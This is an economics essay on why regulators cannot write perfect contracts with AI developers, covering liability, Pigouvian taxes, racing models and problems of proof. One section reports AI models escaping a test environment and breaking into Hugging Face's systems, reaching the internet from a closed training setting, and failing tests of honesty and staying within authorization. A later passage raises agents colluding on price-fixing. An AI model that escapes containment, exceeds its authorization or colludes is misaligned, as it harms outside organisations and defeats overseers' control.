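# Why regulators cannot write perfect contracts with AI developers: unverifiable states, difficult legislation and limited liability

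## What would a perfect contract between a regulator and an AI developer look like?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) decide how fast to move and how careful to be, while other people bear part of the consequences. Governments have long faced the same situation in medicine, nuclear power and finance, and they respond in two broad ways. They issue commands, such as banning a product or requiring a licence, and they change what a company stands to gain or lose through taxes, fines, subsidies and the damages that courts award to victims. A company that cares about its profits will respond to these incentives even if it does not care about the people it might harm.

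Economists analyse these payments with contract theory, which studies how a principal, who wants something done, can motivate an agent, who does the work and has its own interests. For example, an employer (the principal) pays a salesman (the agent) a commission. In regulation, the principal is the regulator, acting on behalf of society, and the agent is the developer. The contract is the set of rules that fixes what the developer will pay or receive for each thing it might do, rather than a signed document.

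Under a perfect contract, a developer acting only in its own interest would choose what is best for everyone. Such a contract is easy to write as a formula but much harder to put into law. Courts and agencies often cannot establish the facts that the contract's payments should depend on, a developer cannot pay more than it has, and legislatures have trouble passing the right terms and keeping them current. Economists call these obstacles contracting frictions.

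### The parts of the contract

A perfect contract is known in the literature as a complete contingent contract. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) defines it as an enforceable agreement that sets the agent's reward for all actions in all states of the world. The paper uses the theory to study how a human designer instructs an AI system, but here the agent is always the company. Its example of an incomplete contract is a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. The parties surely did not mean to require delivery after a hurricane had wiped out the crop, or payment for rotten peas. A complete contract would specify what happens in both cases.

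For a new technology, the hurricane corresponds to the state of the world, written θ, which determines whether the technology is beneficial or harmful. Nobody knows θ for certain while the developer is working. For example, a system may have a flaw that surfaces only after millions of people have come to rely on it.

Social value, v, and the developer's utility, u, both depend on θ and on what the developer does. Social value is the total benefit minus the total harm to everyone, including the developer. The developer's utility is what it gains or loses before any regulation. The difference, v − u, is the incentive wedge. A transfer, t, is any payment that the law imposes on the developer or grants to it, and is positive when the developer pays.

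In a hypothetical case, a developer can earn $10 billion by deploying a system, and there are no other benefits. Deployment may cause $300 billion of harm to other people. The probability of harm is 5%, or 1% if the developer first spends $6 billion on care, meaning testing, safeguards and similar measures.

| Choice | Revenue less cost of care | Expected harm to others | Social value | Developer that pays for no harm | Fully liable developer |
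|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deploy without care | 10 | 15 | −5 | 10 | −5 |
| Deploy with care | 4 | 3 | +1 | 4 | +1 |

Society does best when the developer deploys with care, because spending 6 on precautions reduces expected harm by 12. Left to itself, the developer prefers the worst option for society, deploying without care, because it would pay the full cost of the precautions and bear none of the harm they prevent. A developer that pays for all the harm it causes weighs the same costs and benefits as society, so it takes care.

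### The transfer that turns u into v

Suppose that the regulator could attach a transfer to every combination of an action a and a state θ, and could enforce all of them. Let it choose

t(a, θ) = u(a, θ) − v(a, θ) + c,

where c is any constant. After the transfer the developer has

u(a, θ) − t(a, θ) = v(a, θ) − c.

The developer's payoff now equals social value minus a fixed sum. Because this holds for every action in every state, it also holds on average, whatever probabilities the developer assigns to the states. An action that maximises expected social value therefore also maximises the developer's expected payoff.

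The regulator does not need to know those odds. Developers usually understand their own systems better than any agency does, and under ordinary rules the agency has to worry about what they withhold. Under the perfect contract, the agency can leave the decision to the developer, which will use all its private knowledge as society would want.

The constant doesn't affect the developer's choice, because the developer pays it whatever it does, but it does determine who gets the gains. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a version in which the principal in effect sells the project: the agent pays a lump sum and then keeps all the returns, so it has every reason to make the most productive choice. If the regulator charged such a price for permission to deploy the system in the example, it could ask for up to 1, because that is what a fully liable and careful developer expects to make. Their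 result requires that the agent be risk-neutral, so that it values a gamble at its average payout, and that its wealth not constrain it. The second condition looks demanding here, because a developer that expects to gain 1 would have to pay 300 one time in a hundred.

In the example the developer keeps all the revenue and bears the whole cost of care, so u − v is just the harm to others. Suppose also that the probabilities arise from flaws in the system, with a 1% chance of a flaw that care would not remove, a 4% chance of a flaw that care would remove, and a 95% chance that the system is sound. With c at zero, the contract should then require a developer that deploys to pay 300 if the system has the flaw that care would not remove, whatever precautions the developer took. If the system has the removable flaw, the developer should pay 300 if it skipped the precautions and nothing if it took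 them. If the system is sound, the developer should pay nothing.

### Strict liability and Pigouvian taxes

Strict liability, a rule in existing law, comes close to this schedule. It makes whoever causes a harm pay for it, whether or not they were careless. If a court awards 300 whenever the system does its damage, the developer pays exactly what the perfect contract prescribes in each of the cases above. The court has to establish that the harm occurred, how large it was and that this developer's system caused it, and then collect the money. It doesn't have to find out which flaw the system had or how much the developer spent on testing.

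The match is exact only because the example has no benefits to third parties. When people benefit from a technology without paying for it, the perfect transfer equals the harm minus those benefits, and could well be a subsidy. Strict liability alone would then make the developer too cautious, because it would pay for all the harm but collect only part of the benefit.

Liability applies ex post, after harm has occurred. A Pigouvian tax equals the harm an activity does to others, and a government can levy it ex ante, based on the harm it expects. In the example, the right tax is 15 for deployment without care and 3 for deployment with care. The developer then expects −5 without care and +1 with care, as under full liability, so it takes care. The government collects the tax without having to wait for a disaster or trace its cause.

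But the regulator has to observe whether the developer takes care. A flat tax on deployment would not work, because it takes the same amount either way, so the developer still prefers earning 10 without care to earning 4 with it. If the tax is 3, the developer deploys without care and keeps 7. If the tax is 15, the developer does not deploy at all, and society loses the 1 it could have gained from careful deployment.

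A tax on expected harm also depends on the government's estimate of the risk, whereas liability makes the developer act on its own estimate. Suppose the developer discovers during testing that the chance of harm is 10%, even with care. If it is fully liable, it now expects to make 10 − 6 − 30 = −26 and cancels the launch. If it owes only the tax of 3, it still expects to make 10 − 6 − 3 = 1 and goes ahead.

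This weakness is central to *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), the source of the list of three frictions. The paper models a developer that raises the level of a technology step by step and cannot reverse any step. The level might stand for the size of an AI model or how widely it is deployed. The developer learns about the dangers as it goes, and the regulator does not know what the developer has learnt, or even what it could learn.

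In the November 2025 revision of the paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo apply the model to a Pigouvian tax that charges a constant rate per unit of technology. They set the rate so that the developer, given its initial beliefs, would stop exactly where society wants it to. But each step without a disaster makes the developer a little more confident, and it can become confident enough to continue despite the tax when society, holding the same belief, would want it to stop.

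The damage can be large even when the two sides differ only slightly. In one of their examples, both sides dislike risk, and the regulator's coefficient of risk aversion is 2. If the developer's coefficient is 1.6, the regulator's worst-case payoff levels off as the technology's maximum level rises. If it is 1.4, the worst-case payoff falls without limit. These are worst cases over everything the developer might learn, not forecasts of what a tax would do in practice, but they show that a price that is correct for one belief about the risk may be badly wrong for another. A tax whose rate climbs steeply enough avoids the problem. At the extreme, it becomes a hard quota, a level the developer may not exceed at any price, which is the instrument the two economists favour. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) reworks the quota into a cap on the rate of growth.

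### Why Koh and Sanguanmoo let transfers ignore the state

None of these difficulties would arise if the transfer could depend on θ. Koh and Sanguanmoo agree that such transfers could in principle align incentives perfectly, but they assume that the transfer depends only on how far the developer has gone, for two reasons. First, the regulator may learn of the harms and benefits only in the far future, and a payment due then has little influence on a decision today. Second, the developer has limited liability. Its losses stop at its own assets or at a legal cap, so payments after the fact cannot close the whole wedge. In an appendix to the 2024 version, they let payments depend on outcomes but keep them bounded, and find that this eases the problem without removing it.

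They cite a proposal by the economist Joshua Gans to make AI developers liable and accept that it would close part of the wedge. But they argue that the history of financial crises suggests it would not be enough, since limited liability led managers to take excessive risks with other people's money. The analogy with finance is reasonable, but it does not show how much of the wedge would remain in AI.

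The 2025 revision gives a further argument, which Koh and Sanguanmoo regard as distinctive to technology. They class rules that depend on the true state as best but infeasible, rules fixed in advance as feasible but inferior, and rules that change as the regulator learns as the best available compromise. To charge a developer according to the true state, they reason, the regulator must eventually learn that state, which it can do only if the technology goes far enough to reveal whether it is dangerous. But regulation is meant to stop a dangerous technology before it gets that far, which would prevent the regulator from learning the state.

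The argument is strong where the first clear sign of danger would be the catastrophe itself, but weaker against ordinary liability. A court can award damages for a harm that has happened without knowing whether the technology as a whole is beneficial. In the running example, the perfect contract requires only a bill of 300 on the day of the accident. The case against ex post payments therefore depends more on the other objections, that the harm may be hard to prove or too large to pay for.

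The three frictions appear together in a footnote to the 2024 version, where Koh and Sanguanmoo note that their analysis still applies when there is liability. One can replace u with a transformed utility, ũ, which includes the transfers the developer expects to make ex post, and then ask how ex ante regulation should address the residual wedge, v − ũ. They write that this wedge might reflect limited liability, the difficulty of verifying the state, legislative difficulties, "and so on".

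Suppose the courts could collect 100 of the 300 in the example. The developer would then expect 10 − 5 = 5 without care and 4 − 1 = 3 with it, so it would still skip the precautions. The wedge would shrink by a third, from −15 to −10 for deployment without care and from −3 to −2 for deployment with care.

The footnote lists three plausible reasons why a regulator cannot write a perfect contract, but Koh and Sanguanmoo do not model all three. They address limited liability in the appendix. They account for verification problems by assuming from the outset that transfers do not depend on the state. Their model has no legislature, and in the revision they leave political feasibility to further work, remarking that such constraints might shrink the set of mechanisms available to the regulator.

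### Which transfers each friction removes

The remark about a shrinking set suggests a way to classify the frictions, though neither paper proposes this classification. It is an inference from the perfect contract, which can be thought of as a large table with a row for every action, a column for every state and a payment in each cell. Each friction causes problems in different cells.

Payments can depend only on verifiable facts, meaning facts that can be proved to a court or agency. A fact may be unverifiable even if it is plain to the developer and the regulator's own staff. If two situations look the same to the court, the payment must be the same in both. For example, if victims cannot prove that the system caused their loss, the cell that should contain 300 must match the cell for a sound system that harmed nobody. The contract then amounts to a flat charge on deployment, which cannot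 induce care, as the arithmetic above shows.

Limited liability rules out payments larger than the developer's assets. Even if the court has every fact it needs and a statute requires it to award 300, a developer with less than 300 pays only what it has. Smaller payments are unaffected, so the contract fails only in the states where the harm is greatest.

Legislative difficulty leaves cells empty, or forces many different cells to share one crude figure. Even if the facts are provable and the developer is rich, there may be no rule that covers the case, either because nobody has passed one or because no one can word one precisely enough to separate the case from similar ones. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list similar reasons for gaps in private contracts: the parties cannot foresee every contingency, they cannot always describe one without ambiguity, and thinking through and drafting each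 term takes effort. Private parties can renegotiate when something unexpected happens, but a regulator that needs a new statute has to go back to the legislature.

The frictions overlap somewhat. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also mention terms that the parties leave out because the evidence needed to enforce them would cost too much. If a legislature leaves a payment out of the law for that reason, the gap formally counts as a legislative friction, even though a problem of proof caused it.

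## How far apart are a developer's interests and society's before regulation acts?

Gaps in the contract do little damage if the developer already wants roughly what society wants. How much they matter depends on the size and direction of the incentive wedge, v − u. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume the wedge always has the same direction, so that whatever the two sides believe about the danger, the developer wants to take the technology at least as far as the regulator does. This is plausible for a company racing its rivals, but it can fail because developers also lose from disasters and keep only part of the benefit they create.

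### Three reasons to go too far

Koh and Sanguanmoo give three examples of payoffs that fit their assumption. In each, the developer chooses a level of technology, l, and gains l if the technology turns out to be beneficial or loses exp(C·l) if it turns out to be harmful, where C is a positive constant. Gains therefore grow in proportion to the level, while losses grow exponentially.

In the example of uninternalised harm, the developer and society gain equally from a beneficial technology, but the developer bears only a fraction β of the harm from a dangerous one. Suppose that C is 0.1, the developer bears half the harm, and both sides think the technology is 90% likely to be beneficial. If neither learns anything more, the developer would stop at a level of about 45 and society at about 38. With these payoffs, the gap is ln(1/β)/C, or about 7, and does not depend on the probability. Good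 news about safety therefore raises both stopping points by the same amount, and the developer still goes too far.

The developer may instead gain β times as much as society from a beneficial technology, with β now greater than 1, while both lose equally from a harmful one. If β is 2, the gap is again about 7, because only the ratio of gains to losses affects the choice. Social value includes the developer's own gain, so the developer can gain more than society only if other people lose on balance, even when the technology works as hoped. For instance, competitors might lose customers, or workers might lose wages.

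In the remaining example, the two sides' interests differ even without harm to others, because society dislikes risk more than the developer does. Society's payoff is −exp(−γu), where a higher γ means more risk aversion. With γ at 0.1 and the other numbers unchanged, society would stop at about 19. Making the developer pay for harm to others would not help here, because the two sides disagree about whether a gamble is worth taking, not who bears the loss.

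### Racing

Koh and Sanguanmoo model a single developer. Competition adds another reason to hurry, since a company that waits may lose its market to a faster rival. Gan (2026) tries to measure this effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three companies each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them would destroy what all three stand to gain, and a company that finishes earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize.

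Suppose one of three companies considers waiting another month. Waiting lowers its expected payoff by 0.25% because later money is worth less, and by another 2.5% because its odds of winning the prize fall. The delay also makes all three companies safer, but the company counts only its own third of that protection. It will therefore wait only if the protection is worth three times its 2.75% loss, or about 8.3%. If the three companies decided together, 0.25% would be enough, because their odds of winning don't change if all three wait.

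Gan applies this to the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing companies get through it in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at that speed, so the results don't estimate the real danger. How much of the gap in risk the contest explains also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes about 91% of the gap, but if the companies already count all the hazard that their own research adds, the contest accounts for only about 39%.

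The common rule in this model serves the companies rather than society, because Gan leaves out both outsiders' losses and customers' gains. So even with the public's interests left out, racing can make developers move faster than they themselves would like.

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a developer will not necessarily hold back even if a catastrophe would ruin it too. In a simplified version of the argument, two developers each lose D in a catastrophe, which happens with probability p once either of them deploys. The first to deploy expects W − pD, where W is the winner's prize, and the second expects S − pD, where S is what remains for the loser. The advantage of going first is therefore W − S, however large D is. Even a developer that takes its own loss seriously counts only D, although the two together would lose 2D.

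The risk of catastrophe has no effect on a company's decision to hold back only if holding back does nothing to reduce that risk. In Gan's model, a company that slows down lowers the danger somewhat, so its own exposure to the catastrophe restrains it a little. Tan's conclusion fits a race in which a rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous system.

Both models also assume that developers benefit from arriving early. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, caution in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that this may be wrong. A company that comes second can build on the leader's research and knows more about the market and the rules it will face. If being first is worth little, competition gives a developer much less reason to skimp on safety.

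### What a developer loses from a disaster

Real companies lose something when their systems cause harm, even without regulation, though the numerical example in the previous section assumed they lose nothing. Askell and colleagues point out that customers who can judge a product's safety will pay less for a dangerous one, and that a company with a long future has to worry about its reputation, lawsuits and burdensome regulation. They also stress that many people in these companies care about the effects of their work. They treat companies as pure profit-seekers only as a worst case, and warn that this assumption can be self-fulfilling.

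Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described some of these losses when it filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. It warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). It also told investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand, business and financial results (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*), and acknowledged that people harmed by its models could sue it (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

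A prospectus covers harm to other people mainly insofar as it could cost investors money. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus to cover them. Some risks would appear in both documents, and the size of the gap between the developer's interests and society's depends on how much of the second is missing from the first.

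The gap could be large, because customers punish only the faults they can see and care about. Askell and colleagues doubt that most buyers can assess a complex AI system, and they note that a safety failure can hurt people who never bought the product, as a car with faulty brakes can hurt a pedestrian. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the problem to grow. In their theory, AI agents become cheaper to run while people's capacity to check the agents' work stays limited. Companies then profit from deploying unverified agents, and the risk builds up elsewhere in the economy.

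### When the developer wants too little

Fear of a disaster narrows the gap between the developer's interests and society's, and benefits that the developer cannot capture can reverse it. In the earlier example, revenue was $10 billion, and expected harm was $15 billion without care or $3 billion with it. Suppose now that care costs $8 billion instead of $6 billion, and that users gain $8 billion beyond what they pay.

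| Choice | Developer's utility before regulation (u) | Social value (v) | Wedge (v − u) | Fully liable developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deploy without care | 10 | 3 | −7 | −5 |
| Deploy with care | 2 | 7 | +5 | −1 |

Careful deployment is now worth 7 to society, but a developer that pays for all the harm would lose 1, so it withdraws and society gets nothing. This is worse than no regulation, under which the developer would deploy carelessly and society would still gain 3. Combining full liability with a subsidy of 8 for deployment would solve the problem, because the developer would then expect 3 without care and 7 with it, the same as society. A ceiling on deployment would not help, because this developer wants to stop well below it.

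How common this case is depends on how much of the benefit developers keep. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovating firms keep only 2.2% of the total gains from innovation, with consumers and other producers getting the rest. According to a 2004 post on the economics site Econlib that reports the estimate, the figure probably should not be treated as firm, but a small share is unsurprising. Corporate profits are only 10 or 15% of national output, and much of that is the ordinary return on buildings and equipment.

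If the developer's gain of 10 were 2.2% of the total, everyone else would gain about 445. The expected harm of 15 from careless deployment would be small by comparison, and society's main worry would be that the developer might not deploy at all.

That conclusion does not follow directly for AI, because Nordhaus's figure concerns innovation in general, whereas the decision here is whether one company should release one system now. If the release is delayed, users lose only the difference between that system and the next best one during the delay. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to many of the same business customers, so users may lose little from a delay at one of them, even if AI as a whole benefits them enormously. They would lose more under a rule that slowed every developer at once, and Gan's 69 months leaves out that loss. The wedge is therefore most likely to favour more development where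 no close substitute exists, for example in a medical use that brings in little revenue.

### What the restraint of 2026 reveals

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down several times without a law requiring it, which gives some evidence of how much harm they already take into account. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported. The same month, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

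OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model reached the internet from a training environment that should have been closed. The pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). The company then trained its most advanced models without internet access, which it called "the responsible approach" (Business Standard, *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*). It also cancelled the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*).

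These decisions may reflect real concern for society. OpenAI gave up training time and a release while competing with other developers, and it told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. A company that cared only about next quarter's profits might have fixed the flaw and disclosed as little as possible.

But fear of customers, investors and the law would explain much the same behaviour. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). An agent that exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and it may hurt the business that pays for it first. Shelving the model is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a flaw that customers did not mind. The pauses are better evidence, since the break-ins hurt outsiders,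 but those outsiders were organisations that could complain in public or go to court. Both developers also had investors to reassure. Bloomberg reported in November that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and that Anthropic was days from going public.

The restraint was also brief. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, nearly two months after dropping the earlier model. OpenAI presumably expected to lose more by carrying on than by waiting a few weeks, but it is unknown whether it would have accepted a year's delay.

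The pauses also don't measure the original wedge, because both companies acted under laws that already let victims sue and governments investigate. Outsiders observed something closer to ũ, the developer's utility after the payments it expects to make. If fear of the courts produced some of the caution, a government that abandoned liability because developers already seemed cautious would remove part of the reason for their caution.

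Racing makes motives even harder to judge, because a company that sincerely wants to slow down may still refuse to do so alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz likewise concludes from the company's prospectus that it will not pace development on its own, and that it plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company would probably play that down to investors in any case.

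In Gan's model, a sincere company has some excuse for not slowing down alone. When one company adopts the slow pace of the common rule, its rivals slow only part of the way, and if the prize is smaller, a modest slowdown can even make them speed up. But a company that wanted only to look responsible could also offer to slow down if everyone else does, because the offer commits it to nothing until the others accept. A binding limit on all companies would be a better test of sincerity, because a company that had failed to slow down only because of its rivals should welcome it. However, a market leader might also welcome a limit that kept its rivals behind.

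## Why can payments not simply follow the harm a system causes?

OpenAI and Anthropic showed caution in 2026, but this did not close the wedge. The most direct way to close it would be to make the developer pay for the harm its system causes. In the running example, the developer would owe $300 billion, but a court can order that payment only if the victims can prove their case.

### Knowing a fact and proving it

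When a developer launches a system, nobody may know that it has a flaw. An internal test may then reveal the flaw to the developer alone. If the developer tells the regulator, the flaw is observable to both of them, but it may still not be verifiable, because a court can order a payment only if the evidence meets its standard of proof. An engineer's suspicion or a confidential conversation may fall short of that standard.

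Some facts about an accident are easier to prove than others. A hospital may know that its records were corrupted, while only the AI company can tell from its logs which agent did it, and nobody can tell whether more testing would have prevented it. That last question does not matter under strict liability, but under a negligence rule, which makes companies pay only if they were careless, the hospital has to show what a careful company would have done.

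### How much proof is enough?

Let q be the probability that victims can prove their case if the system harms them. In the running example, a developer that deploys without care has an expected payoff of 10 − 15q billion dollars, and one that takes care has an expected payoff of 4 − 3q billion. Taking care is the better choice only if 12q is greater than 6, which means q must be greater than one half.

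| Chance of proof (q) | Deploy without care | Deploy with care | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −5 | 1 | Takes care |
| 60% | 1 | 2.2 | Takes care |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 | Indifferent |
| 40% | 4 | 2.8 | Skips care |

If the courts make the developer pay in 40% of cases, it still skips the precautions, and society ends up with −5 instead of +1.

In principle, courts could make up for the missing cases by multiplying damages by 1/q. With q at 40%, they would award $750 billion instead of $300 billion, and the developer would again expect −5 without care and +1 with it, provided it could pay that much. Any award above $375 billion would make precautions worthwhile for the developer here. But if the award were below $750 billion, the developer would still pay for less than the full harm on average, so it might deploy other systems that society would be better off without.

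The right multiplier also depends on the kind of harm. If courts award $750 billion for a harm that victims can always prove, even a careful developer expects to lose $3.5 billion (4 − 7.5 = −3.5) and does not deploy.

Developers can influence q, the chance of proof, through the records they keep. Suppose q is 60% with good logs and 40% with poor ones. A developer with good logs takes care and expects a payoff of $2.2 billion, while one with poor logs skips care and expects $4 billion. Developers therefore gain $1.8 billion by keeping poor records.

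### Regulating without using the state

If the state θ cannot be proved at all, a government has to regulate without making any term depend on it. *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (Hitzig and Niswonger, 2022) models this with a firm and a worker who both know the state and a government that cannot verify it. The firm and the worker bargain over pay and "quality", such as how much health insurance the firm provides. Their agreement can affect outsiders, such as taxpayers who pay for care that the insurance does not cover.

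The government can refuse to enforce some levels of quality and set the default terms that apply if the parties fail to agree. Hitzig and Niswonger find that limiting which quality levels are enforceable mainly reduces harm to outsiders, while the default terms mainly affect how the parties split the gains. These tools achieve the best outcome in every state only under restrictive conditions.

An AI developer and a business customer could strike a similar bargain over how much an agent may do without human approval. A government could refuse to enforce contracts that let agents move money unsupervised, and it would not need to know how dangerous each agent is to do so. But the same limit would then apply to safe agents as well as dangerous ones.

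The model assumes that the government cannot collect or make payments, so it does not show that limits work better than taxes. But limits may be preferable for a practical reason. Citing work by the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer, Hitzig and Niswonger note that governments often restrict an activity instead of taxing it because it is cheaper to spot someone breaking a limit than someone paying the wrong amount.

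### Games that reward the truth

Economists disagree about whether a contract can depend on facts that a court cannot verify. If both parties know a fact, their contract could set up a game in which each does best by telling the truth about it. The court would then only have to enforce the rules of the game.

*Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the idea before criticising it. A buyer agrees to pay what a good is worth, which is 14 if its quality is high and 10 if it is low. Both parties can see the quality, but a court can't. The buyer is tempted to claim that the quality is low, so the contract lets the seller challenge the claim. A challenged buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and may then buy the good for 6. If the buyer accepts, the seller receives the 6 and the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller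 also pays a fine of 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

The buyer accepts the offer at 6 only if the good is worth 14. Accepting then brings a gain of 8, compared with 7 on average from the coin toss. If the good is worth 10, accepting brings only 4 and the coin toss 5. The seller therefore earns 15 by challenging a false claim and loses 4 by challenging a true one, whereas letting a claim pass earns 10. As a result, the seller challenges only lies, and a lying buyer ends up with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1, while an honest one ends up with 0.

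Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, use games of this general kind to challenge a common explanation for gaps in contracts, which is that the parties cannot describe every event in advance. They argue that the parties only need to foresee their possible payoffs. The parties can fill in the physical details later, and a suitable game will lead them to do so truthfully. Maskin and Tirole accept that the difficulty of describing events matters in reality, but they argue that the standard theory does not explain why it should.

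Maskin and Tirole's argument assumes that both parties eventually learn the state. It also requires welfare neutrality, which means that if two states differ only in ways that leave everyone's preferences unchanged, the contract must give the parties the same utilities in both. They point out that the standard principal-agent model violates this condition. In that model, the agent's effort affects the principal's profit, and nothing remains to be decided once the profit is known. A risk-neutral principal values another dollar equally after a good year and a bad one, yet the best contract pays the agent differently in the two cases.

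Charging a developer for past harm raises the same difficulty. After an accident, the developer would rather pay less whether or not its system was responsible, so an offer like the one at 6 would not lead it to reveal the truth. A game might work better while there is still a decision to make whose value depends on the state, such as whether to keep the system running.

Aghion and colleagues object that even the original game depends on almost perfect shared knowledge. In their example, each party receives a signal of quality that is nearly always right, and the buyer's is more reliable. If sellers expect buyers to be honest, a buyer with a high signal can safely claim that the quality is low. The seller probably also has a high signal, but will conclude that the buyer saw a low one and is likely to be right. Challenging the claim then looks like a mistake, so the seller lets it pass. Honesty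 breaks down and the buyer pays 10 instead of 14, however small the chance of error in the signals.

More generally, they prove that if a multi-stage game would deliver the outcomes contract theorists usually want under perfect knowledge, some arbitrarily small errors in what the parties know also allow a bad equilibrium.

Laboratory experiments point to further problems. *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2017) found that participants lied in a substantial number of cases even when both sides knew the good's value. *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021) found that large fines provoked retaliation against people who made legitimate challenges, but its redesigned game achieved high rates of truth-telling. *Getting Dynamic Implementation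 to Work* (Chen, Holden and colleagues, 2023) presents two-stage games that in theory withstand small errors and that performed well in experiments.

The critics have therefore not shown that such games can never work. The bigger obstacle for AI is that both parties must know nearly the same thing, and a regulator often doesn't observe the state at all, so it would not know when to challenge the developer. Getting the developer to reveal its private beliefs about risk is a different problem.

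### When proof costs money

Many facts can be proved, but proving them is expensive. In Townsend (1979), *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, a firm knows how well its project has done, but its lender finds out only if the firm pays for an audit. Without an audit, the repayment has to be a fixed sum, because the firm would otherwise report whichever result cost it least. An audit allows the repayment to vary, but the firm will ask for an audit only if its cost and the repayment add up to less than the fixed sum. The best contract of this kind looks much like ordinary debt, with a fixed repayment in good years and, in bad years, an audit, which Townsend compares to bankruptcy.

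A regulator could use the same structure. Suppose it cannot see whether the developer takes care, but the developer can prove it at a cost of k billion dollars. The regulator charges $15 billion for deployment and lowers the charge to $3 billion if the developer proves that it took care. A careful developer then expects a payoff of 10 − 6 − 3 − k = 1 − k billion dollars, and a careless one expects to lose $5 billion. If proof costs less than $1 billion, the developer takes care and pays for the proof. If proof costs more, the developer does not deploy, which is the best outcome for society because careful deployment would gain only $1 billion before the cost of proof.

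Townsend also shows that random audits can work better than fixed ones. In the example, the regulator could charge $3 billion to every developer that claims to have taken care, and audit one in ten of these claims. A developer that lies saves the $6 billion that precautions cost, so a fine of more than $60 billion for a false claim would deter lying. Auditing fewer claims saves money but requires larger fines.

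Townsend assumes that an audit always reveals the truth. For AI, some relevant facts may stay uncertain no matter how much anyone spends on finding them.

### Why harm from AI is hard to prove

Some harm takes years to appear, and Koh and Sanguanmoo argued that a payment due in the far future has little effect on a developer today. In the running example, if each year of delay reduces the weight the developer gives a payment by 10% relative to the weight society gives it, a bill due in seven years counts for less than half. The developer would then skip the precautions even if proof were certain. The effects of delay and uncertain proof multiply, so if a harm takes four years to appear and victims can prove 70% of cases, the bill has only about 46% of its proper weight. Courts can add interest to compensate for delay, but interest doesn't replace evidence lost in the meantime.

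Causation is harder to prove when more companies are involved. A harmful act by an AI agent may depend on the company that trained the model, the business that deployed it and the supplier of a tool the agent used. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a "legal attribution gap", in which existing technical protocols can show that an agent exists and had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. The paper also warns that agents from different organisations could work together towards a common goal by unlawful means, such as price-fixing.

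Some of Blycha and colleagues' examples suggest that the gap is narrower in simple cases. In one, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Blycha and colleagues also argue that a company cannot escape liability just because it could not predict exactly what its agent would do, since liability depends on whether that kind of harm was foreseeable.

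The incentives can fail when a court knows that one of several systems caused the harm but not which one. Suppose there are three developers, and the court divides every bill of $300 billion equally among them. Precautions cost a developer $6 billion and lower its chance of causing harm by four percentage points. Because the developer saves only $100 billion for each accident it prevents, the precautions are worth $4 billion to it, so it skips them, even though the victims receive full compensation.

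When harm is spread across many people, it may be that none of them seeks compensation. If a billion people share the $300 billion loss, each loses $300, which is too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Hitzig and Niswonger mention a similar problem in labour law. Companies that wrongly classified workers as contractors avoided contributions to programmes such as Social Security, and taxpayers bore part of the cost. Few taxpayers would sue over their small share. Group lawsuits and government lawsuits can help, but someone still has to add up the losses and trace them to a source.

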